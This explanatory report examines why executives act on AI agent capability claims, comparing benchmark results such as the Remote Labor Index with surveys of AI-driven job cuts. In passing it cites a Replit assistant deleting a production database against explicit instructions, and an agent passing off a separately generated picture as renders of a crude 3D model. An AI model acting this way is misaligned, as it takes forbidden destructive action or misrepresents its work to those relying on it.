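# Why executives act on AI capability claims that agent benchmarks contradict

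## What executives decide, and what it means for a benchmark to contradict them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or office software. Companies buy agents to do office work that people did before, such as answering customers, reconciling accounts, writing code or preparing research. Because of claims that agents can do this work, some companies also stop hiring, cut jobs or let agents act without supervision. Researchers test how often agents succeed at such work, and the success rates they publish have at times been far lower than the claims implied.

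This mismatch doesn't always involve a mistake. An executive may never have seen the test, the test may cover different work from the company's, or the company may be betting on next year's agents. Telling these explanations apart requires careful wording, because "AI agent" has no agreed meaning and a low score contradicts fewer claims than it first appears to.

### Terms

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no widely accepted definition of an agent, even among the companies that sell them. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that only calls a tool and one that pursues a goal through many steps can therefore both be called agents, though they need different tests.

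The definition of an agent used here is close to those in two international documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses tools and acts on its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) adds that an agent runs in a loop and decides each step as it goes. For example, an employee in an accounts department might tell an agent to match two hundred supplier invoices to their purchase orders. The agent opens the files, queries the accounting system, adjusts when it finds that one supplier has changed its numbering, and lists the mismatches. A chatbot that only explains how to match invoices is not an agent in this sense.

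A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and retries. In the accounts department, the scaffold logs the agent in, keeps its notes between batches and restarts it when the connection drops. Benchmark scores often depend heavily on the scaffold, the prompt and the computing power spent on each answer, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and these settings often differ from those of products in everyday use.

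An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by researchers to measure how often agents succeed. A benchmark for invoice checking could use a hundred old batches, each with a known list of mismatches. The agent would pass a batch only if it found every mismatch and reported no false ones.

A controlled evaluation is a test whose organisers fix the tasks, conditions and scoring beforehand and count every failure. For example, a finance director might pick fifty batches in advance, allow one attempt at each and report all fifty results. The test would not be controlled if a supplier ran the same batches ten times, rewrote its instructions after each run and reported the best result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guidance for tests of language models but considers much of it applicable to agents. The network lists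 tuning a system on the items later used to score it among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the items for the final run. It also recommends preregistration, or agreeing on aims and method before collecting any data.

A capability claim, such as "this agent does what an accounts clerk does", is a statement that an AI system can, or soon will, do a given kind of work. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The clerk claim includes no conditions, so anyone testing it has to supply them.

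### Five decisions

A deployment decision is an organisation's choice to buy, pilot, rely on or plan its staffing around an AI system. These decisions vary widely in how often the AI has to succeed for them to make sense, and in how easy they are to reverse.

Buying a tool for staff requires the least. A clerk who receives a draft list of mismatches keeps what is right and discards the rest. The tool is worthwhile if the good drafts save more time than the clerk loses reading and discarding bad ones, which can happen at a modest success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. If the tool disappoints, the company can let the licence lapse.

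A company can start a pilot without a proven success rate, since the pilot's purpose is to find one. But the pilot needs a fixed period, a small share of the real work, and people who can still do the job by hand. The danger is that it becomes permanent because nobody decided what result would end it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the pilot, much as aviation systems must meet certification requirements before they enter service.

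When a company lets an agent act unattended, it removes the clerk who caught the errors. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. If it handles a thousand invoices a day at that rate, it fails on a hundred of them, and the company may first hear of the failures from its suppliers. The success rate a company needs depends on how much harm a failure does and how many failures a later check catches. Switching the agent off takes a minute but does not undo what it has already done. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

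A hiring freeze takes effect slowly. The company stops replacing people who leave and expects the remaining staff to absorb their work with the help of AI. At first, hardly anyone has left, so the AI has little work to cover. Once one employee in ten has left, either the AI or the remaining employees must cover a tenth of the work. The company can start hiring again, but new people need months to arrive and learn the job.

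If a company cuts jobs expecting AI to take over the work, the AI must be able to do all of it from the day people leave. That includes tasks nobody wrote down, such as remembering which supplier sends duplicates or knowing whom to call about an odd figure. If the AI can't do them, the remaining staff must, and rehiring doesn't bring back the lost knowledge. But job cuts don't always assume that agents can work alone. A company may cut a department from six people to five because five people with a good tool can do the work of six. A low benchmark score for unattended work is a reason against the cut only if the company was relying on agents to work unattended.

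### Four conditions for a contradiction

Benchmark scores often pass for compact summaries of what a model can do, and in that role they shape decisions about adoption, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of fifty-six benchmarks, notes. What a score establishes is narrower. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that it measures at best performance on a specific dataset and problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. In simplified form:

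M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference that someone wants to draw. Their cases come from scientific research, but the logic carries over to a sales claim, and it also runs in reverse. Let C be a capability claim and S a high score on some benchmark. If the claim and the assumptions together imply a high score, then a low score shows only that one or the other is false:

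C ∧ A → S, and therefore ¬S → (¬C ∨ ¬A)

A benchmark score counts against a claim about AI at work only if there are good grounds for assuming that both concern the same kind of work, the same degree of autonomy, the same standard of success and the same date. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, proposes a shorter test, which is to ask exactly what the claim is, what was tested and whether the two match. A match requires all four of the conditions above.

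The wider the gap between the kind of work a benchmark tests and the kind a claim covers, the more evidence the claim needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford brief, discusses a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning in mathematics, which involves a good deal that Olympiad problems never test. The same applies to refuting a claim, so a low score on legal research is poor evidence about how well a system handles invoices. Readers also need to look at a benchmark's tasks, because its label can be unreliable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports cases in which benchmarks with a similar format correlated more strongly with one another than with benchmarks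 of the same supposed concept.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time. An approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency stop. A benchmark that gives the agent a task and grades only the result puts people roughly in the observer's position. Its score is evidence for or against claims about unattended work, but it does not establish what a collaborator could achieve with the same agent.

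When someone says an agent succeeds at a task, they may mean that a client would accept the work, that it equals a professional's, that it passes an automatic check, or that it saved somebody time. The success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, while the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A supplier could quote the first figure and a critic the second without disagreeing about the agent. Claims also differ in how much of the work they cover. "Does the work of an analyst" implies success on most of that work, so a score of 10% contradicts it, but the same score is consistent with "can do some analyst projects".

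A capability claim should be compared with benchmark scores from the same date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. It would be unfair to judge a claim made in November 2026 by the older score, and the newer score does not justify a claim made in October 2025 about what agents could do at the time. The date also determines which models and scaffolds were on sale. A supplier may fairly object that its own scaffold is better than the one in the benchmark, and can support this with a controlled evaluation of its product.

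When a condition isn't met, the benchmark doesn't contradict the claim, but the claim gains no support either. Many claims about AI at work may be neither refuted nor supported by any test that matches them.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company employs analysts, and in a benchmark published this month, the best agent, working alone, matched the quality of a paid analyst on 10% of analyst projects. The company hears three claims.

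| Claim | Same work? | Same autonomy? | Same standard? | Same date? | Does the 10% score contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our agent does the work of an analyst" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "AI will do half of this work in two years" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Our staff are faster with AI" | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The supplier that says its agent does the work of an analyst can respond honestly to a contradicting benchmark in two ways. It can dispute a condition, for instance by arguing that this company's projects are simpler than those in the benchmark, which the company can check on fifty of its own past projects. Or it can make a narrower claim, since Salaudeen and colleagues stress that evidence too weak for a broad claim may still support a better-scoped one. The claim "Our agent drafts the standard tables in an analyst's report" could well be true, but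 it would not justify dismissing the analyst.

The two-year forecast may be foolish, but today's score alone cannot show that, and the pace of improvement is better evidence. If the company dismissed half its analysts this month because of the forecast, that would be an anticipatory decision, meaning a deployment or staffing decision based on what AI is expected to do later. If the company plans for agents to do the analysts' work in the meantime, it is assuming that agents can do that work now, and the 10% score contradicts that assumption.

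An analyst using AI might take a draft that would have failed the benchmark, repair it in an hour and finish well ahead of a colleague who started from nothing. The repairs might also take longer than doing the work from scratch. A score for unattended projects can't show which is true. An uplift study can, because it compares how people perform a task with access to an AI system and how they perform without it, as Bengio and colleagues define it. People can just as easily make the reverse error by treating a study in which analysts worked 20% faster with AI as evidence that the agent could manage without them.

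### Candidate explanations

If a score meets all four conditions and an executive still acts on the claim, six explanations are possible, and several may apply in the same company.

Executives who act on a contradicted claim may never have seen the benchmark result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, but the draft guidance it announces is written mainly for technical staff. If executives act on these claims because they haven't seen the result, showing it to them should change some decisions.

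The result may also have reached the executive in distorted form, as a bare percentage or a headline. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which leaders must reinterpret abstract scores for the settings they oversee, without clear evidence of where the risk and value lie there. In their example, a report of an "11% hallucination rate" rarely makes clear what the 11% is a share of, for which users, or under which conditions, so an executive can easily misunderstand it.

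An executive may have given more weight to a vendor demonstration, where the seller chose which tasks and runs to show, than to the benchmark score. Someone who has watched an agent finish a report in ten minutes vividly remembers that one success, but has seen the benchmark's failures only as numbers.

The executive may also have known the score and judged it irrelevant to the company's own work, sometimes rightly. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed nineteen people for *More than Marketing*, all of whom had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Those in product development and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, and some built their own tests. But a low score could stop a deployment even though a high score did not guarantee one, which makes it more puzzling that executives disregard low scores. The sample included research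 scientists, doctoral students and engineers, so it is weak evidence about chief executives. A company with good reasons to dismiss public benchmarks should at least have some internal test of its own.

An executive may have given more weight to a forecast than to the benchmark score. They can accept that agents fail today and still expect them to succeed before a three-year software contract ends. Given how scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen, that expectation is not absurd, and the question becomes how fast the company should act on it.

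Executives may also have had other motives, such as a need to cut costs, pressure from investors or fear of a competitor. In that case, the capability claim is the public reason for something the company would have done anyway, and even a clear evaluation report would not have changed the outcome.

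## What benchmarks of autonomous work have found

Several benchmarks test whether agents can do professional work from start to finish. In early 2026, one model scored above 70% on one of them and below 3% on another. Interpreting these scores requires knowing what work the agents did and who judged it. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to measuring what employers want to know, because it compares agents' work with work that clients had mostly already paid professionals to do.

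### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built RLI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The freelancers had done an average of 89 jobs there, and they sold the researchers samples of past work for about $41 each. The researchers started with 550 of these samples, filtered them heavily and added 33 projects from elsewhere online, which left a final set of 240. Ten are public, and the researchers keep the rest private so that AI developers can't train on them.

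Each project consists of a brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable a professional produced. One brief asks for five short animations to advertise a new design of earbuds. The input files are pictures of the earbuds and their case, and the professional delivered five video clips and the 3D models used to make them. This project took 60 hours, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. Most projects are smaller, with a median of 11.5 hours and $200, though a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

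The agent receives the brief, the files and a list of the file formats the judges can open, then works alone and submits its work once. In the first round of tests, its instructions also prohibited questions.

Three people then independently compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. Each decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides whether a project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that do. Judges must overlook small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

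The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they were accurate, because almost everything failed, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Better evidence comes from the researchers, who re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed. Two of them also searched 50 randomly chosen projects for good work that the judges had wrongly failed. They found none, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. The first scores could therefore have been several points too low, though not tens of points.

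Mazeika and colleagues excluded from RLI remote work that involves dealing with clients, working in a team or testing a live service, and work whose results take time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. These rules remove customer service, recruiting, project management and digital marketing. They also dropped most legal work, to protect personal data, and all content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding writing makes the score lower than it would be on a sample of all freelance work.

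The remaining work covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. It includes some data analysis, translation and consulting, but no bookkeeping.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent on RLI was the commercial agent Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about five, OpenAI's GPT-5 four and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had succeeded mostly on smaller jobs.

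Many of the failures were easy to spot. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. The successes included advertisements, logos, written reports, interactive charts and sound effects for a retro video game.

The best published score has since risen more than sixteenfold.

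| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 cap per project |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Anthropic's Cowork product as scaffold |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 cap, up to 24 hours, critic agent |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | "High" effort setting |

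Both the models and their working conditions improved over this period. In the first round, the researchers' own scaffolds gave agents an hour per project by default, and Brand and Burnham note that little of the relevant software came preinstalled. The spending cap, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives as $30 per task, made no difference because agents spent $2.34 on average and all stopped before reaching the cap.

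For the July 2026 round, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. They raised the spending cap to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which charges more per token. They also added a critic agent that checks each deliverable against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends it back for revision until it approves the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working alone tend to be too optimistic about their own output. An agent that stops after spending $2 doesn't benefit from a $50 cap, but a critic's requests for revision can lead it to use more of the budget.

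It's hard to say how much of the rise came from the models. Longer hours and better software did little by themselves. Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended both when they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The July scores also varied widely among models that all had a critic. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% on the same budget, while Fable 5 reached 15.8% on three times as much. (新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the 240 projects.) The series measures models and scaffolds together, and the cleanest way to separate their effects would be to run a model from October 2025 in the July 2026 scaffold.

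That is less of a problem for a buyer, who needs both a model and a scaffold anyway. But it means the 2.5% came from particular set-ups, and a company with a better scaffold might have got more out of the same models.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an RLI score of 41.3% for the model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score appears to be the highest RLI score published by early December 2026. The Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scores differ by about one project.

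There are two reasons for caution about this figure. The seller published it, along with its rival's, and the comparison table doesn't give the budget, the scaffold or the judges, so a reader can't tell how closely the conditions match those of July. The sample of 240 projects is also fairly small. If they were a random draw from work of this kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 48%. Neither reason makes the rise doubtful, since the same calculation for October 2025 gives a range of roughly 1% to 5%.

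### Why people still judge the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tested whether it could replace human judges. The judge, itself an agent, opened and inspected both deliverables in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Human judges had found a combined success rate of 3.3% for four older agents, and the researchers adjusted the automated judge's strictness until it gave about the same rate for those agents. They then applied it to two models it had not evaluated before.

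| Model | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. A company could reasonably use such a judge to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether either agent's work was good enough to send to a client.

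One of the projects shows how the overestimate can arise. The task was to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model, along with realistic pictures made from that model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed model and an attractive picture made separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and inspect its geometry. Agents are still weak at operating such software, so an AI judge tends to miss the faults that an AI worker tends to produce. The problem may be worse with newer models, because their failed work is easier to mistake for good work.

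### Three other benchmarks

GDPval, built by OpenAI, covers a much wider range of office work. It includes 44 occupations, done largely on computers, from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. Other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the best result, winning or tying 74% of comparisons (60% wins and 14% ties).

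*APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, covers only three jobs, all well paid. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 160 tasks per profession. The agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, whose file systems contain duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. In one task, it must work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. An AI model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. The best agent in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%.

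*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the benchmarks and, at its top level, the hardest. More than 250 industry experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The 1,490 tasks span 55 fields, and many require specialised software. Programs score most of the work by comparing it with an expert's reference version. In June 2026 the strongest agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest. The average on the hardest tier across the agents tested was under 1%. These scores are probably out of date, since OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Agents' Last Exam among the tests on which the new model leads.

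| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Typical time for a professional | Method of judging | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours on average | People compare with a professional's work | 4% (February 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours on average | People compare with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
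| APEX-Agents | 480 | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours on average | AI model checks a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 | 55 fields, often with specialised software | Days or weeks | Programs check against a reference | Below 50% on the easiest tier, below 10% on the hardest (June 2026) |

### Why the scores differ so much

Differences between models explain little of the spread in scores across benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and at most 2.5% on RLI, though it ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval. The spread persists in late 2026. According to Anthropic's comparison table, GPT-6 Astra scores 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, 41.4% on a test of business workflows and 20.8% on RLI.

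Task length doesn't explain the differences in agents' scores across the four benchmarks, although Brand and Burnham give it as one reason for RLI's low scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet agents did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety also found that, within RLI, agents succeeded at least as often on projects that had taken a professional a long time as on shorter ones. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. An executive therefore can't assume that agents will manage a company's short jobs before its long ones.

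The form of the output matters more. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets and other office files, while many RLI tasks require video, sound or 3D models, which AI models handle much less well than text. In the first round, agents in one of RLI's scaffolds also had to use separate AI tools to generate video, so their work showed those tools' weaknesses, such as garbled lettering.

The choice of tasks also pushed scores up or down. RLI left out writing that AI could already do. Mercor's experts used AI models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. GDPval's reviewers removed only the more trivial tasks. None of these choices is wrong, but because of them, completing 30% of APEX-Agents tasks doesn't mean an agent could do 30% of a lawyer's week.

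Scoring rules have a large effect too. In RLI, a project with nine good parts and one bad one can simply fail. The bathroom project, for example, asks for three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, a lighting plan, an electrical plan and several other drawings. Suppose a project has ten parts, the agent gets each of them right with probability p, and one error sinks the whole project. The chance of success is then p¹⁰:

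- 11% if p = 0.80
- 35% if p = 0.90
- 60% if p = 0.95

Real projects don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since errors cluster and clients forgive some of them. But it shows how an agent can do most parts of a project well and still fail most projects. It may also partly explain why RLI scores could rise so steeply, because a moderate improvement on each part produces a large increase in the number of projects completed successfully.

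### How little of the economy the tests cover

The US government's 2018 classification of occupations has 867 entries, many of them physical jobs. GDPval covers 44 occupations and APEX-Agents covers three. Sun and colleagues mapped 16 major earlier benchmarks onto their own list of 55 fields of digital work and found that 13 of the fields had no coverage. Agents' Last Exam nominally covers those 13, but some of its fields have only a few tasks, and 323 of its 1,490 tasks were still awaiting a final quality check when the researchers described it.

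Even within an occupation, the benchmarks test only some of the work. In all three that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result. The request never changes partway through, and the agent doesn't need to know the company's policies or what happened with the same customer last year. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not show that AI can automate whole professions. They would expect people in those jobs to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

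An agent that fails at clean, fully specified projects is unlikely to succeed at messier versions of them, but one that succeeds may still fail at the messier versions. A low score therefore counts against a capability claim more strongly than a high score supports one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the institute's own tasks.

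### Which claims the scores contradict

In late 2025, the best score on RLI was 2.5%, which contradicted any claim that agents could take over freelance design, video, animation or architecture projects and deliver work that clients would accept. Even a claim that an agent could handle a fifth of these projects unattended was far too high, after generous allowance for judging errors and weak scaffolds.

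The same scores did not contradict a claim that AI could draft a report or a price quote as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues themselves described models as close to human level on some writing, web search and administrative tasks, citing GDPval. RLI also did not contradict claims about customer service or bookkeeping, because it tested neither. An executive who cut a support team in late 2025 may have had poor evidence for the decision, but the 2.5% result was not evidence against it.

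In early 2026, an agent scored 30% on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from the work of banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers. This contradicted the claim that an agent could do most of these professionals' demanding tasks alone, although the designers had deliberately made the benchmark's tasks hard for AI.

By late 2026, RLI contradicts fewer claims about agents. Fable 5.2, the best model, completes 41.3% of the projects, so the claim that agents can do most of this work on their own is still false for the projects in RLI, though no longer by a wide margin. The claim that agents can do a fifth of it is now true of the best models. Claims about agents in general also need more care than they did a year earlier, because Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as its nearest rivals. A company that bases a decision on the 41.3% should make sure it is buying Fable 5.2.

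When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra scored 20.8% on RLI, which means it failed to match the professional on about four in five projects. That contradicts OpenAI's description for the kinds of projects in the benchmark, but it can't refute the claim for the economy as a whole, because most economically valuable work lies outside RLI and Astra may do better there. GDPval would have been a natural test of this, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's test scores.

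Sceptics also need to update their claims. In October 2025 it was fair to say that agents could complete almost none of these freelance projects, but as of December 2026, results on the same benchmark contradict that claim.

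## What executives have done and the reasons they give

In December 2025, the best agent on RLI could complete about one project in forty. That month, most executives in one international survey said their companies had already cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. In another survey that winter, more than nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies. The results differ so much partly because the surveys covered different groups of executives and used different questions.

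### Cuts made in anticipation

The best-known evidence for early job cuts comes from Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance*. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, quotes the main results:

| What the company had done | Share of companies |
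|---|---|
| Small or moderate job cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large job cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Slower hiring in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large job cuts after actually implementing AI | 2% |

The first three groups appear not to overlap, so 60% of the companies had cut jobs early and another 29% had only slowed hiring, for a total of 89%. Some reports confuse the 60% and 89% figures. The Return on AI Institute's *Study*, a press release for the full report, says nearly 90% had "reduced or frozen hiring", while CFOtech Asia's *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (2026) gives almost 60% for the same thing.

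Another version of the release has the headline *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The ratio appears to compare the 60% that made early cuts of any size with the 2% that made large cuts after implementation. It is fairer to compare only large cuts, which 21% made early and 2% made after implementation, a ratio of about ten to one. The release has no figure for smaller cuts after implementation.

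In the survey, 90% of organisations reported getting some value from AI, so companies that cut jobs early may have found it useful. But only 9% named generative AI, the kind that powers today's agents, as their most valuable type. Half named analytical AI and 40% named rule-based automation, both much older technologies.

Srinivasan is chief executive of the Return on AI Institute, the research partner of Scaled Agile, a company that sells training. The institute mainly advises companies to measure AI's value and train their staff, so it benefits from reporting that companies act before they measure, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

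### Replaced roles and lost jobs

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a regular survey of US finance chiefs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 734 financial executives surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. Their median company had 118 employees. Press reports often mention 750 executives because an earlier version, which the Atlanta Fed (2026) described in March, had 748 responses.

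One question asked executives to describe the roles of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". Half answered that AI would replace nobody, 6% were unsure, and 44% described at least some replacement. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reported the 44% as planning AI-related job cuts. But the question also covered past replacements, and a company can replace a role without dismissing anyone, for instance by moving the employee to other work.

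The survey also asked how AI would change total employment at each company over the next 12 months. Baslandze and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the US economy and estimated a net loss of about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. The 95% confidence interval runs from 262,000 to 741,000. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average, while smaller companies expected a slight increase.

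The "9x" in Angelo's headline is the ratio of these 502,000 jobs to the 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, as counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The larger number is an estimate of the net change in jobs, including vacancies that companies never fill, so the ratio doesn't show that executives expected nine times as many layoffs.

The survey also revealed a gap between two estimates of productivity. Executives estimated directly how much AI had raised output per worker. They also estimated its effects on revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculated a second figure:

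implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

The study's *Internet Appendix* (2026) reports an average direct estimate of 1.8% for 2025 and an implied figure of 0.6%. For 2026, executives directly forecast 3.0%, while their revenue and employment forecasts implied 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because companies notice faster work before it brings in revenue. They point out that the direct estimates for 2025 are close to the implied figures for 2026. However, the 2026 figures are forecasts, and overly optimistic executives could have produced the same pattern. The lower figure for 2025 also depends on executives' judgement of what AI did to revenue, so it isn't an independent measurement.

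Executives rated production efficiency highest among their reasons for investing in AI, at 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reducing labour costs scored 2.0, near the bottom of the list. Executives may prefer to give the more agreeable reason, and some may publicly blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway.

### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports the largest of these surveys. It covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Executives reported how AI adoption had "affected the number of employees" in their business over the past three years,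 and what effect they expected over the next three. They answered similar questions about productivity, defined as sales per employee.

| | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who saw or expected no effect on employment | More than 90% | 63% |
| Average effect on employment | About zero | −0.7% |
| Executives who saw or expected no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
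| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +1.4% |

British and American executives expected the largest job losses. In the UK, executives reported an average effect on employment of −0.14% over the past three years and expected −1.4% over the next three. In the US, the figures were −0.09% and −1.2%. The British forecast fell from −0.8% in spring 2025 to −1.4% by the winter.

Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected job losses how these would come about. Hiring fewer people, rather than layoffs, accounted for about two-thirds of the expected reduction.

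The averages are rough because executives chose from five broad categories. The researchers counted every effect larger than 5% as 7.5%, so a company that cut 40% of its staff would count as cutting 7.5%. The averages could therefore miss a few very large cuts, but not widespread ones, because more than nine in ten executives reported no effect.

Yotzov and colleagues also checked how well executives had predicted their companies' growth one year ahead. On average, each extra percentage point of predicted employment growth went with about half a point more actual growth. The forecasts are therefore informative, but companies that predict unusually large changes tend to change less than they predicted. Forecasts about AI may well be less accurate, because they cover three years and executives have little experience to draw on.

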